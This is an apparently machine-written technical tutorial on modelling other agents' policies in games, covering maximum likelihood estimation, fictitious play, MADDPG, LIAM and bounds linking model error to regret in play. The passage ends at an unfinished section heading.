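# Learning models of other agents' policies from noisy observations, and why approximate models can fall short of optimal play

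## Games, policies and models of other agents

Opponent modelling means estimating how another agent behaves from a record of what it has done. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a poker program, a bidder in an auction, a self-driving car or a person. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), defines a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the modelled agent, such as its next action, its goal or its class of behaviour. The models discussed below predict actions. Much of the early work dealt with chess and other competitive games, so researchers still say "opponent" even when the other agent is a partner. The agent that builds the model is called the learner.

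### A small game, played once and then repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, at the same moment and without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or to defect. The name comes from a story about two prisoners under separate interrogation, each of whom can stay silent or inform on the other. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, give the payoffs that a 2005 tournament of computer programs used. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell:

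| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Learner defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating. Steady cooperation is also better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn each player an average of 2.5 a round.

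In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can react to the history, which is everything they have seen so far. To compare long streams of payoffs, theorists use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and weight each round's payoff γ times as heavily as the previous round's. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The best-known policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Au and Nau write it as a table with one entry for each possible outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 if the learner cooperated in that round and with probability 0 if the learner defected, regardless of its own last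 move. Other policies are partly random, for example cooperating with probability 0.3 after a defection.

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, extends a repeated game by letting the payoff table change between rounds. Suppose the two players are fishing boats on one lake, cooperating means keeping to a quota, and whenever both boats break the quota, every payoff halves until both have kept it for a round. The lake has two states, full and depleted, and the players' actions move it between them. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists what a full description needs: the agents, the states, the actions open to each agent, the rewards, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted. A policy may depend on the state as well as the history, and a repeated game is a stochastic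 game with only one state.

### Best responses, equilibria and the regret of a model

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the others. Against tit-for-tat with γ = 0.9, a learner that always cooperates earns a discounted total of 30. One that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of about 26.3. Permanent cooperation is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat. It is a poor reply to a player who always cooperates, against whom permanent defection earns 50, and to a player who always defects, against whom cooperation earns nothing.

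A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, but repeating the game adds others. At γ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium because neither can do better than 30. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. A learner that knows the rules and knows that its counterpart plays some equilibrium policy therefore still has to observe the counterpart's play to learn which policy it faces.

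Equilibrium play can also be needlessly cautious. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move with equal probability, which scores zero on average whatever the other player does, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Murphy gives the example of an opponent who plays rock 60% of the time. If that opponent splits the remainder evenly between paper and scissors, a learner who always plays paper averages 0.4 a round. According to Albrecht and Stone, the dominant method in game-playing programs was to plan against a worst-case opponent, and researchers turned to modelling opponents because real players have limitations that a program can exploit.

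Such gains depend on how good the model is, and the natural yardstick is the payoff that a bad one costs. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, define the regret of a model in this way. Write π for the other agent's true policy, π̂ for the learner's model of it, BR for a best response, and u for the learner's expected payoff when it plays the policy in the first slot against the policy in the second:

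$$R(\hat\pi) = u(\mathrm{BR}(\pi), \pi) - u(\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi), \pi)$$

Both terms measure payoffs against the real agent. The model enters only through the response that the learner picks.

A learner that mistakes a tit-for-tat player for an unconditional cooperator, and never revises its model, defects in every round. It earns 14 when it could have earned 30, a regret of 16. If it instead mistakes an unconditional cooperator for a tit-for-tat player, it cooperates in every round and earns 30 when it could have earned 50, a regret of 20. In a single-round game, every model has zero regret, however badly it predicts, because defecting is the best response to every policy. Regret is therefore a better measure of a model than predictive accuracy when the goal is a high payoff.

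### Why model the other agent at all

The plainest reason is that the other agent's actions help to determine the learner's payoff. A learner could still decline to model anyone and treat the others as part of the scenery. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions earn reward, can run in exactly this way. Murphy writes out the transition function that such an agent *i* faces:

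$$\mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the next state, and *a*₋ᵢ are the other agents' actions. The function 𝒯 on the right is the game's true transition rule. The one on the left describes the transitions agent *i* experiences, averaged over the other agents' actions, so it depends on their policies π*ⱼ*. When another agent changes its policy, the transitions agent *i* experiences change too, even though the game's rules stay the same. This is called non-stationarity. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that it invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms, since an agent's return can change even when its own policy does not.

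Even an agent with a fixed policy can look erratic to a learner that has no model of it. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating yields 3 in some rounds and 0 in others, and a learner that keeps one running average per action will treat the difference as noise. If the learner also records its own previous move, it can predict the payoff, because cooperating yields 3 after it has cooperated and 0 after it has defected.

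How much a model helps in practice varies with the game. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) trained neural networks to compete with another agent for food on an 11×11 grid, where fog hid everything beyond a certain distance. They gave some networks an extra input, a map of where the opponent was probably heading. Some training runs without this input failed in three of the four set-ups that used one-step learning updates, but none failed with it. Where training succeeded, agents with the extra input achieved between 95% and 99.9% of the value of an even game, compared with 77% to 88% for agents without it on the map with scattered food.

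The advantage disappeared when the opponent was a pursuer that tracked the learner, and also where food was so plentiful that both kinds of agent did well. Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the prediction after training. The benefit remained on the food-rich map, so there the model had mainly made learning steadier, and the trained agent hardly needed the forecast during play. Results from two small maps cannot settle the general question, but they are evidence against the assumption that modelling the opponent is always worthwhile.

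### Why a model goes wrong

A learner may have too few observations to estimate a partner's policy accurately. A partner who cooperates with 70% probability in each round will cooperate in all of the first three rounds about one time in three. A learner that uses the observed frequency as its estimate will then conclude that the partner always cooperates.

Observation noise occurs when the learner misreads the other player's action, for example by recording a defection when the other player cooperated. The misreading rate, ε, is the probability of such an error. Au and Nau stress that a misperception does not change the outcome of the round, so if both players cooperated, both still earn 3. A learner that cooperated and saw its payoff immediately could detect the mistake, because it earns 3 only when the other player also cooperates. Observation noise therefore does the most harm when payoffs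 are delayed, combined across rounds or uncertain.

With execution noise the action itself goes astray. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives the example of someone who intends to cooperate but defects for lack of resources. The defection is real and the payoffs change with it. Game theorists speak of a trembling hand, and *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) supplies the arithmetic. If a player means to cooperate with probability *q*, and its hand slips with probability δ, it actually cooperates with probability

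$$(1-\delta)\,q + \delta\,(1-q)$$

A tit-for-tat player with a 10% chance of slipping cooperates 90% of the time after its opponent cooperates and 10% of the time after its opponent defects. If only cooperation can fail, for example when the player lacks the resources to cooperate, it never cooperates after its opponent defects.

When the other player sometimes takes an action it didn't intend, the learner's counts still correctly describe what that player does, but not what it was trying to do. The counts are wrong about both if the learner misreads the actions.

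Under partial observation, the learner never sees some of what happened. When a poker player folds, for example, the cards go back into the deck unseen. In negotiation, Nguyen and colleagues note, a rejected offer may reflect the other side's private valuation of the goods or merely its bargaining tactics. Hidden information and noise often occur together. Albrecht and Stone point out that a player in robot soccer may have to infer a pass from changes in the ball's position, speed and direction.

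Finally, the other agent's policy may change. For example, a partner might cooperate for fifty rounds, notice that the learner never retaliates, and start to defect. Lin and colleagues call this policy drift. The history then mixes data from several policies, and the older data describe a policy the partner no longer follows. An agent can also change its actions without changing its policy. Tit-for-tat may switch often between cooperation and defection, but it always follows the same rule, so a model that takes the previous round into account can capture it completely. Drift is harder to handle when the other agent is also building a model, because the learner may then need to estimate what the other agent expects the learner to do.

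More rounds of play reduce the error that comes from scarce data, but they do not by themselves correct misread observations, reveal folded hands or bring old data up to date. Even after many rounds, a learner that misreads what it observes can form a very precise but inaccurate estimate of another agent's policy.

### Fitting one policy, or weighing several

Most methods for predicting an agent's actions from its past actions fall into two families. In the first, which Albrecht and Stone call policy reconstruction, the learner chooses a general form for the model and adjusts its parameters to fit the observed actions. The simplest version counts how often each action occurred, as in fictitious play (1951). Richer versions keep separate counts for each situation, and the number of situations grows quickly as the model remembers more. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes,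 so a model that remembers one round needs four probabilities, while a model that remembers three rounds needs 64. Policy reconstruction can represent any policy that the chosen form allows, but it may need many observations before its estimates are useful.

Type-based reasoning starts from a finite list of complete policies that the other agent might be following. The learner gives each candidate a probability and raises or lowers it according to how well that candidate predicted the latest action. This can identify the other agent's policy very quickly. Suppose the list holds only tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, and that neither agent makes mistakes in acting or in observing the other's actions. As long as the learner cooperates, the two candidates make identical predictions. If the learner defects once, it can tell which policy the other agent is following in the next round,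 because tit-for-tat would defect and an unconditional cooperator would not.

This faster approach depends on its list of candidate policies. If the list contains neither the true policy nor anything like it, the predictions can be badly wrong, and Albrecht and Stone add that the learner cannot detect this from the probabilities alone. The probabilities always sum to one across the candidates, so some candidate ranks highest even when all of them are poor. The families of methods overlap, since a candidate can itself be a model that the learner fitted to an earlier partner or keeps fitting during play.

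## Fitting another agent's policy by maximum likelihood

The standard way to score a model of another agent's policy is by its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the actions the learner saw. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the model with the highest likelihood. For a policy small enough to write as a table, this means counting how often the agent took each action in each situation. The same method also works for neural networks, where counting is impossible because most situations never occur twice.

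### From a record of play to a likelihood

Suppose the learner has watched the other agent act *T* times and has written down each situation *s*ₜ together with the action *a*ₜ that the agent took in it. The situation may be the state of the game, the outcome of the previous round or anything else that the model takes into account. If the other agent followed a model π̂, the probability of this run of actions would be the product of the probabilities π̂(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ). The learner's own moves and the game's random events had probabilities too, but those do not depend on π̂ and so cannot affect which model comes out best. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best model unchanged:

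$$\ell(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{s} \sum_{a} n(s,a)\, \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the other agent took action *a* in situation *s*.

Now let the model be a table with its own probability for every action in every situation. The entries for one situation do not constrain those for another, so the learner can maximise each situation's part of the sum separately. Yu (2010), in *Likelihood and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, shows that the solution is the observed frequency:

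$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} n(s,a')}$$

The proof uses the fact that ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Write *q*(*a*) for the observed frequencies in one situation and *p*(*a*) for any rival set of probabilities. Summing over the actions that occurred gives

$$\sum_a q(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \;\le\; \sum_a q(a)\left(\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

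So Σ *q* ln *p* is at most Σ *q* ln *q*, and the two are equal only when *p* and *q* are the same. Multiplying these sums by the number of visits to the situation gives the log-likelihoods of the rival *p* and the observed frequencies *q*, so no rival fits better than the observed frequencies.

### What unlimited data would give

The shortfall in that inequality is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

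$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The KL divergence KL(*q* ‖ *p*) measures how much worse a model *p* predicts data drawn from the true policy *q* than *q* itself does, in log-probability per observation. If a partner cooperates with probability 0.9, a model that puts the probability at 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37, and one that puts it at 0.99 has a divergence of 0.14. A model that puts it at exactly 1 has an infinite divergence, because the partner will eventually defect, which the model treats as impossible.

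If the other agent keeps to one policy π, the average log-likelihood of any given model settles down as observations accumulate. Nowak and Melgarejo (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use the law of large numbers to show that the gap between the true distribution's average and the model's tends to the KL divergence. For a policy with many situations, the limit is a weighted sum:

$$\frac{1}{T}\big[\ell(\pi) - \ell(\hat\pi)\big] \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_s d(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

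The weight *d*(*s*) is the long-run share of observations that come from situation *s*. The true policy's log-likelihood does not depend on the learner's model, so with unlimited data, maximising the likelihood means minimising this weighted divergence.

The law of large numbers applies to a model chosen in advance, but the fitted model changes with every new observation, so the law alone does not prove that the estimate converges. Nowak and Melgarejo therefore add two conditions. The averages must approach their limits uniformly over all the models under consideration, and any model a given distance from the truth must be worse by a definite margin. Under these conditions, the estimate converges to the true parameters.

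A learner that always cooperates never sees how its partner reacts to defection, so those situations have weight *d*(*s*) = 0, and any guess about them fits equally well however long the record grows. Yu shows that when the model is too simple to express the true policy, the estimate converges to whichever allowed model has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For example, if the learner cooperates in half of all rounds and fits a single cooperation rate to a tit-for-tat partner, the estimate will approach 0.5, which is the correct average but can't be used to predict when the partner will cooperate.

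### A worked example with counts

Suppose a learner has recorded fifty of its partner's moves in the prisoner's dilemma, along with what happened in the round before each one.

| Previous round | Times seen | Partner then cooperated | Observed frequency | Add-one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Learner cooperated, partner defected | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
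| Learner defected, partner cooperated | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Both defected | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The partner looks like a tit-for-tat player with lapses. But exact tit-for-tat has a likelihood of zero, because the partner defected five times after the learner cooperated and cooperated twice after the learner defected.

The bottom row has the same problem in a less obvious form. Two observations are enough to give cooperation after mutual defection a probability of zero, and a single such cooperation in round 52 would then send the log-likelihood of the fitted model to minus infinity. The usual remedy is add-one smoothing, in which the learner pretends to have seen every action once more than it did. With *K* possible actions, the estimate becomes

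$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a) + 1}{\sum_{a'} n(s,a') + K}$$

The bottom row moves from 0/2 to 1/4, while the top row barely changes, from 27/30 to 28/32.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) derives the same numbers from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of action probabilities, with one parameter per action called a pseudocount. Setting every pseudocount to 1 makes all sets of probabilities equally likely at the start. Each observed action then adds 1 to its own pseudocount. The mean of the resulting distribution is the add-one estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty in that estimate. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.19 for the bottom row and 0.06 for the top one.

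If the partner never cooperates after mutual defection, the raw frequency is correctly zero and smoothing introduces an error, which shrinks as observations accumulate.

The modeller must also decide how much of the history to include in the model. Extra parameters can only raise the maximum likelihood, so choosing by likelihood alone always leads to the larger table. Yu describes a common correction, Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which equals 2*d* − 2ℓ for a model with *d* free parameters. The model with the lowest AIC is chosen. For these fifty moves, the four-row table has a log-likelihood of −19.3 and an AIC of 46.5. A two-row table, with one row for each possible previous move by the learner, has values of −20.1 and 44.1. A single overall cooperation rate has values of −28.7 and 59.3. AIC therefore selects the two-row table, which gives cooperation a probability of 0.875 after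 the learner cooperates and 0.2 after it defects. Yu also discusses the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty grows with the number of observations. It selects the same table here, although on small samples it tends to select models that are too simple.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the oldest use of such counts in game theory. Each player assumes that the others draw their moves from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from the frequencies of their past moves, and plays the action with the highest expected payoff against the estimate.

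Albrecht and colleagues trace a game of rock-paper-scissors in which both players follow this rule. Both open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. In round 2 each has seen only rock, so both play paper. By round 4 each has counted one rock and two papers, which makes paper and scissors equally good, so both play paper again. After that third paper, scissors is the better choice, and both play it from round 5 to round 9 before returning to rock. The runs of each action grow longer, and the action frequencies change more slowly. Over 500 rounds the frequencies spiral in towards one third each, the game's only equilibrium.

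Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The result does not extend to all games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which play can cycle forever.

Even where the frequencies converge, the players themselves do not randomise. Anyone who knew the rule and had seen the history could work out a fictitious player's next move and beat it every time. The rule also looks only one round ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma it therefore always defects, whatever the counts, and forgoes the gains from steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player. A better estimate would not help, since the fault lies in the form of the model and in the short-sighted response. (Misread actions add a separate problem by corrupting the counts themselves.)

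Albrecht and colleagues describe an extension that addresses both weaknesses. The learner keeps separate counts for each state and also learns a value *Q*ᵢ for each combination of everyone's actions, which includes the rewards expected later on. It then averages over what the others are likely to do:

$$AV_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

The learner picks the action with the highest *AV*ᵢ. In a task where agents gather food on a grid, this method reached the best joint policy after about 500,000 steps, averaged over fifty training runs. Agents that learned without modelling each other took about 600,000.

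In that experiment the agents' policies drifted as they learned, but simple counting assumes a fixed policy. Albrecht and colleagues suggest giving recent actions more weight, for example using only the last ten actions in each state. A short window follows changes quickly but gives a noisy estimate. For a partner who cooperates 70% of the time, the frequency over ten moves has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.014 over a thousand.

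### Neural networks and MADDPG

Unlike a table, a neural network can use what it has learned from similar states to predict actions in a state the learner has never visited. The learner can fit the network by the same criterion. The loss for each recorded action is the negative log-probability that the network gave to that action. This is the cross-entropy loss, and minimising it over a data set is the same as maximising the likelihood. The best fit no longer has a formula, so the learner adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

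Some researchers use squared error instead. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), each agent fits private models of how every other agent acts and gossips by minimising the squared difference between the models' predictions and its own record of past encounters with that agent. This method requires differentiable models, as does LOLA, which anticipates how another agent will learn. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, a table fitted by squared error contains the observed frequencies, just as one fitted by maximum likelihood does. But log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If the model gave an action a probability of one in a thousand and the action occurs, the squared error is about 1 and the log loss is 6.9. At one in a million, the squared error is still about 1, but the log loss doubles to 13.8.

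*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an early system that fitted neural models of other agents by likelihood. Each agent trains an actor, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic, which estimates the agent's future reward from information about the whole game and the actions of all the agents. The critic is used only during training. Because it takes everyone's actions as input, changes in the other agents' policies do not alter the transitions it learns from, which removes one source of non-stationarity.

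The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next step:

$$\hat y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

Here *x′* is the next state of the game as the critic sees it, and *Q*ᵢ′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The target depends on what every agent would do next, so the learner must know the other agents' policies or estimate them. To estimate agent *j*'s policy, Lowe and colleagues minimise

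$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat\mu_j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat\mu_j)\big]$$

where μ̂*ⱼ* is the model and *oⱼ* is what agent *j* observed. The first term is the negative log-likelihood. The second contains the entropy *H*, which is highest when the model gives all actions equal probability. Like add-one smoothing, it pulls the model away from extreme predictions, and λ sets how strongly.

Before each critic update, the learner takes a single gradient step on its model of agent *j*, using *j*'s latest actions from its store of past experience, rather than refitting the model from scratch. Because *j*'s policy is still changing, the model lags behind it. The model is used only to supply the other agents' next actions in ŷ. After training, the actor runs on its own observations, without the critic or the model, so the agent does not update its estimate of a partner's policy during play.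 Fitting the model also requires the other agents' observations, which are available in a simulator but which a real rival would not share.

Lowe and colleagues tested the fitted models in a cooperative task with λ = 0.001. A speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move, and a listener can move among three coloured landmarks but does not know which is the target. When the agents had access to each other's true policies, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of trials, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, a similar method whose critic sees only one agent's information. With fitted policies, the success rate was the same and learning was not much slower, even though the speaker's model of the listener had a fairly large KL divergence from the listener's real policy. As in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the poor fit did not reduce success. However, the test covers only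 one cooperative task, and in MADDPG a bad prediction can affect play only through the critic's training.

### Modelling an agent the learner cannot fully see

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduces LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), a model that a learning agent can use during play without access to the other agent's observations or actions. An encoder compresses the learner's own observations and past actions into a short list of numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct from that list what the other agent saw and did at the same moment. The loss is the squared error on the other agent's observation plus the negative log-probability of its action, so part of the training is still maximum likelihood. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, and the learner's policy takes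 the encoder's output as an extra input.

LIAM was tested in a speaker-listener task, a foraging game and a predator-prey chase, with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each. The lower benchmark was an agent with no explicit model of the others, and the upper benchmark was an agent that could see their observations and actions during play. In all three games, LIAM's average reward was closer to the upper benchmark.

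In the speaker-listener task, the encoder gathers information from the partner's reactions to the learner's messages. Each agent has a colour that only its partner can see, and must reach the landmark of that colour. After ten steps, LIAM reconstructed both the partner's action and the learner's own hidden colour with more than 90% accuracy. In one episode, the decoded colour was wrong at step 7, and the learner set off towards the blue landmark although its colour was red. It sent several different messages, the partner's reactions corrected the estimate, and the learner turned round. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed the learner's own actions from the encoder's input, rewards fell significantly, because the encoder could no longer relate the partner's reactions to the actions that had prompted them.

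The method works only if the other agent's behaviour affects what the learner observes. Otherwise, LIAM learns an average over all the policies in its training. LIAM also predicted other agents' actions less accurately in the foraging and predator-prey games, where those agents were often out of sight.

LIAM still needs the other agents' true observations and actions during training. In *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that these may be unavailable even in a simulator, for example when a third party supplies the opponent. Their method predicts the opponents' actions from the learner's own observations and trains these predictions using only the learner's reward. They report better results than existing methods on several team games. The loss does not include the opponents' real actions, so this is no longer maximum likelihood. The predictions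 may therefore differ from the opponents' true policies if wrong predictions earn as much reward.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) questions whether actions are the right thing to predict. It retested LIAM against other methods. LIAM did well in Kuhn poker, a small card game whose hands last two or three steps, but worse in predator-prey and foraging games with more complex rewards. The paper then introduces a system with four encoders, which predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states of the game and the learner's own future rewards. The system learns how much weight to give each encoder.

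The reward predictor mattered most in two of the four games. In Kuhn poker, where the opponent's hidden card is the main unknown, the weight shifted towards the opponent's observations and future states. Each encoder, used alone, did poorly in at least one game, so the model that best fits an opponent's next action is not always the most useful one for the learner.

### Separating steadier training from useful forecasts

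An agent with an opponent model may score higher because the forecasts help it choose better actions, or because the extra network makes training more reliable. Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the forecasts in their foraging experiment to distinguish these explanations. To train the forecaster, they checked after each game which food the opponent had reached and labelled all the steps leading up to it with that location. They blurred each label slightly, so that near misses were penalised less, and trained the network to minimise the KL divergence between label and forecast, which is maximum likelihood with destinations in place of actions. They also trained the forecaster in advance on games between hand-written players, because otherwise the network that chose the moves soon learned to ignore the forecasts.

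One map had five foods close together and the other had seven scattered behind walls. Agents could see two cells in thick fog and five in thin fog. The learning updates looked either one step or three steps ahead, and the one-step version was much harder to train reliably. Each set-up had three training runs against a greedy forager that made for the nearest food. Petran and Edelkamp then compared agents with and without the forecaster over 1,000 games per run, first with the forecasts available and then with the forecast map blanked out. The last two columns give the lead of the agents with the forecaster, in foods per game:

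| Map and fog | Steps ahead | Opponent | Lead with forecasts | Lead with forecasts blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, thick | 3 | Greedy forager | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Scattered, thick | 3 | Unfamiliar forager | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Scattered, thin | 3 | Greedy forager | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Scattered, thin | 3 | Unfamiliar forager | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Scattered, thin | 1 | Greedy forager | +1.50 | +0.84 |
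| Crowded, thick | 1 | Greedy forager | +0.57 | +0.53 |
| Crowded, thick | 1 | Pursuer | +0.48 | +0.44 |

With three-step updates on the scattered map, training went well with or without the forecaster, and blanking the forecasts usually removed the lead of the agents trained with it. Those agents were using the forecasts to choose their moves, and they relied on them more when they could see less. Against the greedy forager, blanking lost them 1.10 foods per game in thick fog and 0.48 in thin fog. With one-step updates, much or nearly all of the lead remained after blanking, so most of the benefit had come during training. This is clearest with the pursuer. Forecasting its moves adds little because it chases the learner, yet agents trained with the forecaster still came out ahead.

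These figures are somewhat uncertain because each set-up was run only three times, and several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. An agent trained with a forecast map also never received a blank one during training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input, as Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge.

When both the forecaster and the baseline were also given a map of where food and the opponent probably were, the forecaster's lead against the greedy forager on the scattered map fell from 0.90 to 0.60 foods in thick fog and from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog. In thin fog, this simple estimate of positions provided almost all the benefit that had seemed to come from the opponent model. The forecaster also receives a history of observations that the baseline lacks, so its steadier training might come from that history rather than from modelling the opponent. Testing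 this would require a baseline with the same history and no forecast.

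## How errors in the model become losses in play

In a one-round game, the regret of a model has a ceiling that depends on how much is at stake and how far the model is from the truth. Let Δ be the gap between the learner's highest and lowest possible payoffs. Measure the model's error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities:

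$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \hat\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\pi(a) - \hat\pi(a)|$$

If a partner cooperates with probability 0.9 and the model puts it at 0.8, the distance is 0.1. Replacing π with π̂ shifts that much probability from some actions to others, and each unit of shifted probability changes the learner's expected payoff by at most Δ. So for any policy σ that the learner might play, u(σ, π) and u(σ, π̂) differ by at most Δ·TV. Now write σ* for the best response to the true policy and σ̂ for the best response to the model:

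$$\begin{aligned}
u(\sigma^*, \pi) &\le u(\sigma^*, \hat\pi) + \Delta\,\mathrm{TV} \\
u(\sigma^*, \hat\pi) &\le u(\hat\sigma, \hat\pi) \\
u(\hat\sigma, \hat\pi) &\le u(\hat\sigma, \pi) + \Delta\,\mathrm{TV}
\end{aligned}$$

Combining the three lines gives R(π̂) ≤ 2Δ·TV. The factor of two arises because a wrong model can both underestimate the value of the optimal policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

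Maximum likelihood works on the KL divergence, not on total variation, but Pinsker's inequality connects them: KL(π ‖ π̂) is at least 2·TV². Take two actions, and let the first have true probability *p* and modelled probability *q*. The derivative of KL − 2(*p* − *q*)² with respect to *q* is

$$(q - p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\right)$$

Since *q*(1 − *q*) is never more than ¼, the second factor is never negative. The expression therefore falls until *q* reaches *p*, where it equals zero, and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. With more than two actions, put those that the model underrates in one group and the rest in another. Grouping leaves the total variation unchanged and can only lower the KL divergence, so the inequality still holds. The bound becomes

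$$R(\hat\pi) \le \Delta \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)}$$

A perfect fit guarantees zero regret, but the upper bound on regret falls slowly as data is added. For a table fitted to accurate data, the divergence is typically inversely proportional to the number of observations. The bound scales with the square root of the divergence, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

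### Why a better fit can cost more

Below the ceiling, a model that fits the opponent better may not earn a higher payoff. The example here uses two opponents in rock-paper-scissors, with a win again worth 1 and a loss −1. Probabilities are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| | First opponent | Second opponent |
|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Model | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 | 0.53, 0.27, 0.20 |
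| KL divergence | 0.0140 | 0.0144 |
| Best response to the truth | Paper, earning 0.10 | Paper, earning 0.40 |
| Best response to the model | Scissors, earning −0.10 | Paper, earning 0.40 |
| Regret per round | 0.20 | 0 |

Both models shift seven percentage points of probability from rock to paper, so the total variation distance is 0.07 and the bound guarantees only that regret is at most 0.28. The second model fits slightly worse than the first but leads to no regret.

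The difference arises because the first model's error crosses a decision boundary. Paper earns more than scissors exactly when the opponent plays rock more than a third of the time. The first model's estimate for rock is 0.33, just below that threshold. With estimates of 0.34 for rock and 0.36 for paper, the learner would have played paper and lost nothing. Regret therefore jumps from 0 to 0.20 when the estimate for rock falls below one third. Against the second opponent, paper leads the next-best move by 0.40. An error of 0.07 can change the difference between two moves' payoffs by at most 0.28, so no model this close to the truth could have caused a loss.

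Sampling error alone can push an estimate over the boundary. After 100 correctly observed rounds, the estimated frequency of rock falls below a third about 9% of the time for the first opponent and almost never for the second.

### How errors build up over many rounds

In a repeated game, one mispredicted action can lead to a different history and so to different behaviour in every later round. Suppose that the model is within a distance τ of the true policy in every situation. One can pair play against the model with play against the real agent so that, while the two histories agree, they diverge in the next round with probability at most τ. After that, every payoff may differ. Summing over the round in which the histories first diverge gives

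$$R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\tau\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-\tau)\big)}$$

In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, a model error of 0.07 in every situation gives an upper bound on the loss of about 43 points. Discounted totals only range from 0 to 50, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a model that is easily accurate enough for one round gives little protection over many rounds.

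*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a "safe horizon" for planning with an inaccurate model. This is the longest effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), at which the paper guarantees that the harm from the model's errors stays within a chosen tolerance. This safe horizon is unlimited for a perfect model and shrinks almost to a single step for a maximally inaccurate one.

### Situations that play never reaches

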